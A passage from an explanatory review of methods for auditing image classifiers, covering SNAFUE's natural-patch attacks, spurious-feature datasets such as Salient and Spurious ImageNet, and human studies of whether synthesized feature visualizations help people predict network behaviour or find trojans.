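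The researchers also tried to make the network classify traffic lights as flies, but the natural patches they chose did not produce that label. Another set of synthetic patches suggested that the network associated "bikini" with a particular type of skin, which the researchers describe as a socially harmful bias. They show this association only in synthetic images, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the traffic light.

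### SNAFUE's large tests

Because SNAFUE needs nobody to guess which objects to try, Casper and colleagues could test thousands of class pairs on an ordinary ResNet-18.

The researchers started with the nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks that they knew of. Three came from the activation atlases, three from their own 2021 work, and three from work by Evan Hernandez and colleagues, who had worked from descriptions of neurons. Given the source and target classes, SNAFUE found working patches for all nine. Most of the searches found features similar to those in the original attack, and some found new ones.

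Next, they paired each of the 1,000 classes with the five that the network most often confused it with. For each of these 5,000 pairs, SNAFUE returned ten natural patches, which the researchers pasted at random places in photographs of the source class. Each patch covered about 15% of the picture. They defined a patch's success rate as the share of photographs labelled as the target class with the patch, minus the share labelled that way without it.

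They also tested pairs of unrelated classes, using ten types of clothing as sources and ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs, as targets. Clothing usually appears on people, and the researchers wanted to know how a vehicle's vision system might fail to detect a pedestrian.

| Classes | Pairs | Natural patches | Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | Pairs with a patch that worked on at least one photograph |
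|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 5,000 | 50,000 | 3,451 (6.9%) | 4,999 |
| Clothing and traffic | 100 | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | 87 |

For comparison, the researchers cut patches from the centres of target-class photographs and screened them just as strictly. Of these, 10.4% had a success rate of at least 50%. Pasting part of a real target object into a picture arguably makes the target label correct, so this control shows roughly how often patches reach that rate when the label is defensible. SNAFUE's patches reached it two thirds as often, although its filter is meant to exclude anything that looks like the target class. Some of them probably did show target-class features, since the filter sometimes lets these through, and the researchers don't report how many of the 3,451 would surprise a person.

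Screening also favours patches that do well by chance. The researchers apparently used the same 50 validation photographs of each source class to choose the patches and to score them. A patch that works on 40% of such photographs overall has about a one in ten chance of working on at least half of a set of 50. The control patches went through the same screening, so this affects the individual percentages more than the comparison with the controls.

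The criterion in the table's last column is much easier to meet. A pair counts if any of its ten patches works on any of the 50 photographs, which gives each pair 500 chances. The result of 87 out of 100 pairs is therefore less informative for an auditor than the result of one patch in 1,000.

### Dataset bias and misgeneralization

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of flaw among SNAFUE's results. One is dataset bias, where the network has learned something that was true of its training photographs. A cat makes the network label an envelope as a carton, presumably because people often photograph cats in boxes, and a young child makes it label a bicycle built for two as a tricycle.

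The other is misgeneralization, where the training objective was right but the network learned a poor solution. The network treats black and white birds like killer whales, parallel lines like spatulas, and red or orange cars like fiddler crabs. Presumably few photographs of fiddler crabs contain cars, so the network probably treats the cars like crabs because it represents the two similarly.

The attacks on InceptionV1 fall into the same categories. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans, which would be dataset bias. The baseball and the shark's mouth merely look alike to the network.

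The distinction affects how each flaw could be repaired. If cats in boxes are the problem, one could add photographs of cats with envelopes, or of cartons without cats, to the training set. For the cars and crabs, there is no obvious imbalance to correct, though training on the pasted scenes with the cars labelled as cars might help.

However, the researchers seem to have assigned the examples to the two groups using their own judgement. To check the first group, one could count the cats in training photographs of cartons and envelopes. If cats were equally rare in both, dataset bias would be a poor explanation. One could also remove the cats from the carton photographs, retrain the network and see whether the attack still worked.

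### Sparse final layers

Other researchers have asked people to label a network's features directly. A ResNet-50 uses 2,048 features for each class, which is too many to inspect. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, therefore kept the network's features but retrained its last layer with a penalty on the weights β:

λ [(1 − α)/2 · Σβ² + α Σ|β|]

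The absolute values in the second term push many weights to exactly zero. About 20 to 30 features per class are enough for similar accuracy. In the version compared in detail, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

To find spurious features, they chose 1,000 pairs of classes that shared a feature, both for the original network and for the sparse one. Crowdworkers saw the class names and the three photographs from each class that activated the feature most. They said whether the six photographs shared a pattern, described it, and judged for each class whether the pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings. Using two classes helps isolate the pattern, since photographs of one class have many things in common. The workers found a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse network, but judged a smaller fraction of those patterns to be spurious.

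This task used only natural photographs, so it provides no evidence for synthesized images. To confirm some of the findings, Wong and colleagues edited photographs by hand. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse network classify a photograph as "ballplayer", and adding water made it classify one as "snorkel". They report that such edits consistently changed the sparse network's prediction and sometimes the original network's, but they give no success rate.

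They did use synthesized images to explain errors. For a photograph x with correct class l and wrong prediction p, they scored each feature j by

γⱼ = (wₚⱼ − wₗⱼ) φⱼ(x)

which is how much it favours the wrong class over the right one. They used an adversarially trained network, meaning one that had trained on images altered to fool it, because such networks give clearer synthesized images. With a sparse final layer, about a quarter of its errors disappeared when the researchers set the highest-scoring feature to zero.

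Crowdworkers saw 1,330 of these misclassified photographs without labels. Each photograph appeared beside synthesized images of two features, the one that most favoured the correct class and the one that most favoured the wrong class. In 71% of cases, the crowdworkers said the image for the wrong class matched the photograph, and in 60% they judged it the better match. When the researchers substituted a randomly chosen feature, these figures were 17% and 11%.

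This is good evidence that people can connect a synthesized image with the part of a photograph that caused an error. Making this connection is easier than finding the flaw, because the researchers had already located the responsible feature and selected errors with a single main cause. The participants weren't shown natural photographs of the same features, so we can't tell from the study which kind of image would have helped more.

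### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, worked with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 232 ImageNet classes, including those on which several models had been most and least accurate. For each class, they chose the five neurons with the highest value of

weight for the class × average activation on photographs that the network assigns to the class

This resembles the rule for choosing inner neurons in the 12-trojan benchmark, but that rule averages over photographs of every class. The narrower average used here makes it much easier to select a feature specific to one class.

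Crowdworkers saw the five photographs that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of the responsible regions, and versions of the photographs optimized to activate the neuron even more. They also saw a definition of the class and three typical photographs, then said whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each of the 1,160 neurons. A majority called 160 of them spurious, and these affected 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious.

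The optimized photographs were meant to settle unclear cases. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, while the optimized version exaggerated the wires. This shows how synthesis can help, but the workers always saw all three kinds of image together, and Singla and Feizi did not test how many of the workers' answers would have changed without the optimized photographs.

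To test whether ordinary networks rely on these features, they added noise to the regions the heatmaps marked:

x′ = x + σ (z · m)

Here m is the heatmap, z is random noise and σ sets the strength of the noise. For "drake", a standard ResNet-50 started with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any one of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any feature of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6.

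In 34 of the 93 classes, adding noise to some spurious feature reduced accuracy at least 20% more than adding noise to some feature of the object. This comparison is lenient because it can set a class's most important spurious feature against its least important genuine one. The heatmaps are also imprecise, so noise meant for the water may have reached the bird.

Even with perfect heatmaps, this test would only show whether the water is necessary for the network to output "drake" when there is a duck in the picture, not whether water alone is enough.

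### Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues, who found the hummingbird feeders, tested whether the feature alone is enough. They used combinations of neurons because a single neuron often serves several classes. For class k, they multiplied each activation by its weight, which gives the vector ψ(x) with entries wₖⱼ φⱼ(x). They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which ψ varies most among the class's training photographs. The contribution of direction v to the class logit is

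α(x) = (Σⱼ vⱼ) · (v · (ψ(x) − ψ̄))

where ψ̄ is the average of ψ over those photographs. The contributions of all the directions add up to the logit, apart from a constant.

Looking for variation helps find features that appear in only some of the photographs. Suppose a feeder adds 10 to the "hummingbird" logit but appears in 15% of the photographs, while a plumage pattern adds 2 in all of them. (The 15% is real and the other numbers are invented.) The feeder adds 1.5 on average, so a ranking by average contribution would put the plumage first. The variance of the feeder's contribution is 10² × 0.15 × 0.85 = 12.75 and the plumage's is zero, so principal component analysis would pick out the feeder.

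For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, the researchers synthesized an image by starting from plain grey and maximizing α. For each class, they kept the ten directions whose images the network most confidently assigned to that class. This favours harmful features, since labelling an image "hummingbird" when it shows a feeder but no bird suggests a flaw in the network.

A machine learning researcher then looked at each synthesized image together with five training photographs and heatmaps for all six. To count as spurious, a feature had to dominate the synthesized image, appear consistently in the photographs and account for most of the heatmaps. Labelling all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. A second person checked the 337 features the first had marked and kept 322, in 233 classes.

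Neuhaus et al. write that the photographs are in principle enough to identify a spurious feature, and that the synthesized image helps in judging how harmful the feature is. They did not test this by having someone label the features without the synthesized images. Someone could still do that and compare how often the labels made with and without the synthesized images agree with tests on real photographs.

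For their own tests, the researchers ranked nine million photographs from another collection, OpenImages, by α. They looked for ones that lacked the class object but got its label from the adversarially trained network and three ordinary ones. The top 625 for each class they illustrated included between 77 such photographs ("hummingbird") and 179 ("freight car", which the networks associate with graffiti). The photographs are unaltered, so neither an unnatural patch nor an imprecise heatmap can explain the errors.

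They also built a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. A model's score is how often it gives a real example of the class a higher probability for that class than a photograph of the spurious feature alone. A model that ignores the feature should score close to 1. The adversarially trained network scored 0.63, and ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet scored between 0.80 and 0.88 in their main comparison. A photograph qualified only if at least two of the four original networks had mislabelled it, so these scores don't measure how often a random picture of a feeder would cause an error.

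Training on more classes helped. A larger version of ImageNet has separate classes for features such as bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, which should discourage a network from treating them as part of something else. A vision transformer that was first trained on the larger set scored 0.92, compared with 0.85 for one trained only on the standard set. This supports dataset bias as the main cause, although classes such as "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected.

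The researchers could also reduce the problem without retraining by removing the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the logit:

zₖ′ = zₖ − Σ max(α(x), 0)

where the sum runs over the class's spurious directions. This raised the adversarially trained network's score from 0.63 to 0.76 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The improvement is partly built in, because the researchers had chosen the test photographs for their high values of α. When they transferred the correction to other networks, the scores usually rose by 0.03 or less.

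### Diffusion models and automated experiments

Newer methods generate images with diffusion models, which can produce realistic pictures even when the classifier has not had adversarial training. In *DiG-IN* (2024), Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein adjust the inputs to a diffusion model so that the picture maximizes an objective based on the classifier. The objective can be a neuron's activation, as in ordinary feature visualization, or the disagreement between two classifiers. Maximizing disagreement helps an auditor who doesn't know which feature to look for, because if two classifiers give a picture incompatible labels, at least one must be wrong. *DiG-IN* found systematic errors in CLIP-based classifiers this way. As with FEUD, some details in the pictures may come from the diffusion model and not the classifier.

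*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, from 2025, automates the testing as well. An AI agent proposes an attribute that a vision model might rely on, generates images with and without it, and measures the model's response. If the results don't fit the hypothesis, the agent revises it and runs new experiments. Unlike activation maximization, which uses the model's gradients to create images, this method creates them from a hypothesis in words. This should produce cleaner comparisons, but the method can miss features that the agent never proposes.

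The researchers tested the agent on 130 models they built to depend on known attributes, and it did better when it could revise its conclusions. They also used it to find dependencies in CLIP's image encoder and in YOLOv8, a widely used object detector.

SpurLens, also from 2025, looks for spurious cues in multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. A language model suggests objects that often appear with the target, and an object detector sorts real photographs by whether they contain those objects. Comparing the multimodal model's answers on the two groups shows that it recognizes the target less reliably when the suggested objects are missing, and more often reports a target that isn't there when they are present. SpurLens uses no activation maximization or other image synthesis. A list of plausible objects may be all an auditor needs to find common cues like these,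 but it would be unlikely to include an association like the one between baseballs and sharks.

### Why nobody can count the missed flaws

All of these methods can show that a flaw exists, but none can show how many remain. If a network has N flaws and a search finds F of them, the miss rate is

1 − F/N

Researchers can determine F by testing each candidate on photographs, but they can't determine N for an ordinary network because N includes flaws that nobody has found.

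For example, in SNAFUE's clothing and traffic test, none of the ten patches worked on any photograph for 13 of the 100 pairs. Perhaps no natural object would have worked, or SNAFUE may have missed one that would. Trying every image in its collection would show whether it had missed one there, but not whether an object outside the collection would work.

Comparing two searches can at least show that one of them missed something. A later extension of Salient ImageNet found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, nearly twice as many as Neuhaus and colleagues found with stricter criteria, but it missed the feeders for "hummingbird", the graffiti for "freight car" and the plants for "koala". The network it examined relies on all three.

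Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, and one could try the same with flaws. If two searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, of which m are the same, the estimate is

N ≈ n₁ n₂ / m

If one search finds 300 flaws and the other finds 200, with 100 in common, this gives an estimate of 600. The estimate assumes that flaws found by one search are no more likely than others to be found by the second. But Salient ImageNet and Spurious ImageNet both rely on the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and on heatmaps and synthesized images. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals such as gender or race, which don't occupy a particular region of the picture. If both searches missed 400 such flaws, the true total in the example could be 1,000, and the estimate would still be 600.

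The total also depends on what counts as one flaw. Neuhaus and colleagues found separate directions for a whole feeder and for part of one, which could count as one flaw or two.

Implanted flaws avoid these problems because the researchers know the full list. For example, SNAFUE's miss rate was 50% for the four patch triggers that Casper and colleagues added to its candidate images. That figure may not apply to feeders or graffiti, which networks learn from many ordinary photographs. The nine earlier copy/paste attacks are closer to ordinary flaws, but they are unusually easy to find. People discovered them because they stood out in synthesized images or descriptions of neurons, so finding all nine again is weak evidence that SNAFUE would find less obvious ones.

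## How well people predict a network's behaviour from synthesized images

Researchers don't need to know a classifier's flaws to test whether synthesized images help people understand it. They show someone images made for one part of the network, then ask how that part will respond to new photographs. Running the photographs through the network gives the correct answer.

### Choosing between two photographs

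Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could use synthesized images to predict the activations of channels inside InceptionV1. For each channel, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. To make the task as easy as possible, one photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom.

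The ten people in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesized examples, 92% of the time with ImageNet photographs, and close to the chance level of 50% without examples. The photographs, included only as a baseline, also made people more confident and almost four seconds faster when they answered correctly.

A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking, as did an online repeat with 260 people that Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) report in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

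| Experiment | Synthesized examples | Natural examples |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment, 18 examples | 82% | 92% |
| Second laboratory experiment, 18 examples | 72% | 91% |
| Second laboratory experiment, one example | about 65% | 73% |
| Online repeat | 65% | 84% |

People consistently predict better from natural examples, but their scores with synthesized images vary a lot between experiments, so the 82% is probably not typical.

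Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between lay people and participants who knew about such networks. This weakens Casper's argument that experienced viewers would have done better than crowdworkers in the trojan survey, although that survey used a different task. Participants also did not do significantly better on channels that looked especially easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones.

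One could object that natural examples have an unfair advantage when the test images are natural too. The researchers reply that the purpose of explaining a network is to show what it does with natural inputs. That is reasonable for everyday use, but less so for an auditor worried about an unusual input.

### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of feature visualization claim that optimization separates what causes a network's response from what accompanies it, such as a bird from the branch it sits on.

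Zimmermann and colleagues tested this claim in their 2021 study. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering about 16% of the picture. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. Five groups of 50 people saw different examples beforehand:

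- People who saw synthesized images were right 67% of the time.
- People who saw natural photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important region were right 66% to 67% of the time.
- People who saw no examples were right 60% of the time.

The control group did better than chance because people can often guess which part of a photograph matters. A simple rule, choosing the copy that hides less of the main object, was right 63% of the time. Synthesized images improved on this rule by only about four percentage points. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers, so careless answers are unlikely to explain the small gain.

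Natural examples lost their advantage in this task. Perhaps they help people match whole scenes, which is enough to choose between two different photographs but not between two parts of the same one. The results don't support the claim about causes, because if it were true, synthesized images should have done clearly better than natural ones. The study covered only 18 channels of one network, and its margins of error were three to five points, so it could have missed a small difference.

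A later experiment used the same task to test MACO, the refinement of the Fourier method. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 174 people took part, and the units came from the output layer instead of from inside the network. Both the visualization method and the network affected how often people were right, and a vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to interpret. The regression results in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.6 times as high for a ResNet-50 as for the transformer.

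### Larger and newer networks

Larger networks might be easier to interpret, since they have more room to give each feature its own unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They compared nine networks with 7 to 89 million parameters and training sets of about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people took part, again choosing between two photographs.

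With natural examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest. With synthesized examples, people tended to score lower on the more accurate networks. They did better with natural examples on every network for which the researchers tried both kinds. The researchers didn't try synthesized examples for the vision transformers because they had no visualization method they trusted for those networks. Adversarial training made a ResNet-50's synthesized images more useful, but natural examples still helped far more.

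People can score above chance on the two-photograph task even without informative examples of what strongly activates a feature, which affects these comparisons. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating examples. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. The transformer's score was about 27 points above its new baseline, compared with 23 for the ResNet-50. The control group of Borowski and colleagues could not have revealed this shortcut, because it saw no weakly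 activating examples either.

Colin and colleagues therefore used tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating wrong options. Participants saw a MACO image, nine natural photographs and their heatmaps for one feature, then either clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The researchers analysed answers from 377 people on six vision transformers. Clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images, where 50 is chance, and between 71 and 80 for four more general models of the same size class, including CLIP. A model's performance on other visual tasks did not predict how interpretable it was.

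Confidence was also a poor guide to performance. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, even though it had the lowest click score and their descriptions of its features agreed least. Since everyone saw synthesized and natural images together, the study doesn't show what the synthesized ones contributed.

### More recognizable images

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) try to make visualizations clearer by replacing activation maximization. Their method adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of about 50 real reference images. This penalizes patterns that repeat across the whole image unless they also do so in the reference images.

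In one study, 58 people rated how well images matched a class name, rated how well they matched a set of photographs, and described images without any hint. VITAL did better than the older methods on all three tasks. The descriptions are the most relevant to an auditor, who also has no class name or list of options for the hidden feature. However, the study scored them by their similarity to the class name, so this task measured whether people recognized the class, not whether they could predict the network's mistakes.

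For a trojaned network, a better picture of the class could be less useful for finding the trigger. VITAL uses random photographs of a class as references. If an auditor supplies clean photographs of cicadas, the method will steer the image towards a cicada and away from a fork, which is the trigger. If the references come from the poisoned training set, about 20 of the 50 will contain forks, but the auditor could then find the trigger by looking through the photographs.

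### What a maximum leaves open

In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues also made the two-photograph task slightly harder for two networks by taking the test images from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of from the most extreme activations. These images still activated the unit more than about 99% of photographs do, but the scores of people with synthesized examples fell almost to chance. Scores with natural examples also dropped sharply. The examples had mostly taught people about the most extreme inputs.

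Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove that this problem has no general solution. Suppose someone knows which inputs make a function f highest and lowest, and its values there. This is the most that a perfect search for extreme images could provide. To predict f(x) for a new input x, the person can always guess the midpoint, and the error will be at most

(f_max − f_min)/2

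No other way of guessing can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, even when the function is known never to decrease.

For a small example based on their proof, let x be the visible share of a fork, from 0 to 1, and consider two units:

f₁(x) = 0 for x ≤ ½, and 2x − 1 for x > ½

f₂(x) = 2x for x ≤ ½, and 1 for x > ½

Both units give 0 when there is no fork and 1 when the whole fork is visible, so an empty scene and a complete fork could be the extreme images for either. When half the fork is hidden, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 1. Someone who has seen only the extremes can't tell which unit it is, and a guess of 0.5 will be wrong by 0.5 in both cases. (The second unit reaches its maximum at other inputs too, but this isn't essential. The functions x⁸ and 1 − (1 − x)⁸ each have a single maximum, at 1, and their values at ½ are 0.004 and 0.996.)

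The same argument applies to natural examples if they show only the strongest responses. It is consistent with the experiments in which people beat chance, because it concerns what one can guarantee for every possible function, and the functions that networks learn in practice may be easier to predict than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often they are easier, and know of no way to tell in advance whether a given unit will be easy to predict.

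An auditor can find a flaw without being able to predict everything the network does. If the auditor pastes a fork into several photographs and the network labels them "cicada", the failure is real regardless of how the network behaves on other images. Being unable to predict the rest of its behaviour matters more for claims about how often forks cause the error, or claims that the network has no other triggers.

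### Whether the network processes both kinds of image alike

A synthesized image of a cat might activate the "cat" output by a different route from the one that photographs of cats take. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues compared activations in each layer of InceptionV1 using rank correlation, which measures whether two images activate the same units most and least. They put the result on a scale:

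(s_v − s_d)/(s_s − s_d)

Here s_v is the average similarity between a class's visualization and its photographs, s_s is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and s_d is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score is 1 when the visualization resembles the class's photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 when it resembles them only as much as photographs of other classes do.

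The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The researchers conclude that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images, and recommend using them to explore ideas rather than to confirm them. Differences in the earliest layers may not matter much, since those layers respond to edges and simple textures. Differences in the middle layers are harder to dismiss, because those layers are supposed to detect parts of objects.

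Synthesized images can contain information about a fault even when the network processes them unusually. For example, Denain and Steinhardt used caricatures to distinguish trojaned networks from clean ones without needing a person to interpret the images. When people do interpret such images, they can be misled, because a model's maker can make its visualizations deceptive.

### Why the results may not carry over to trojans

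Someone could answer every question in these experiments correctly and still miss a trojan. For example, if a trojan makes the "cicada" output respond to forks, a person who believes it responds only to cicadas will still be right about nearly any pair of ordinary photographs, because random test photographs rarely contain forks.

The advantage of natural examples also depends on which photographs they are drawn from. The nine photographs that most activate "bullfrog" would presumably show bullfrogs, not the benchmark's smiley patch. The few validation photographs in which a fork triggers the trojan would be among the examples only if they activated "cicada" more strongly than most of the 50 photographs of real cicadas. A synthesis tool can, at least in principle, produce a trigger that is missing from the data.

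The trojan survey fits this reasoning, since SNAFUE's natural photographs worked nearly as well as the best synthesized images on natural-feature trojans but much less well on patch trojans. The comparison is rough because SNAFUE doesn't simply show the strongest examples.

A direct test would combine the two kinds of experiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, recommends having people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs and comparing them with a group that sees no explanation. For the fork trojan, researchers could show one group synthesized images for "cicada", another group natural examples, and a third group nothing. All three groups would see pairs of similar photographs, one with a fork and one with a spoon, and say which the network labels "cicada". The researchers would have to choose photographs on which the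 trojan works.
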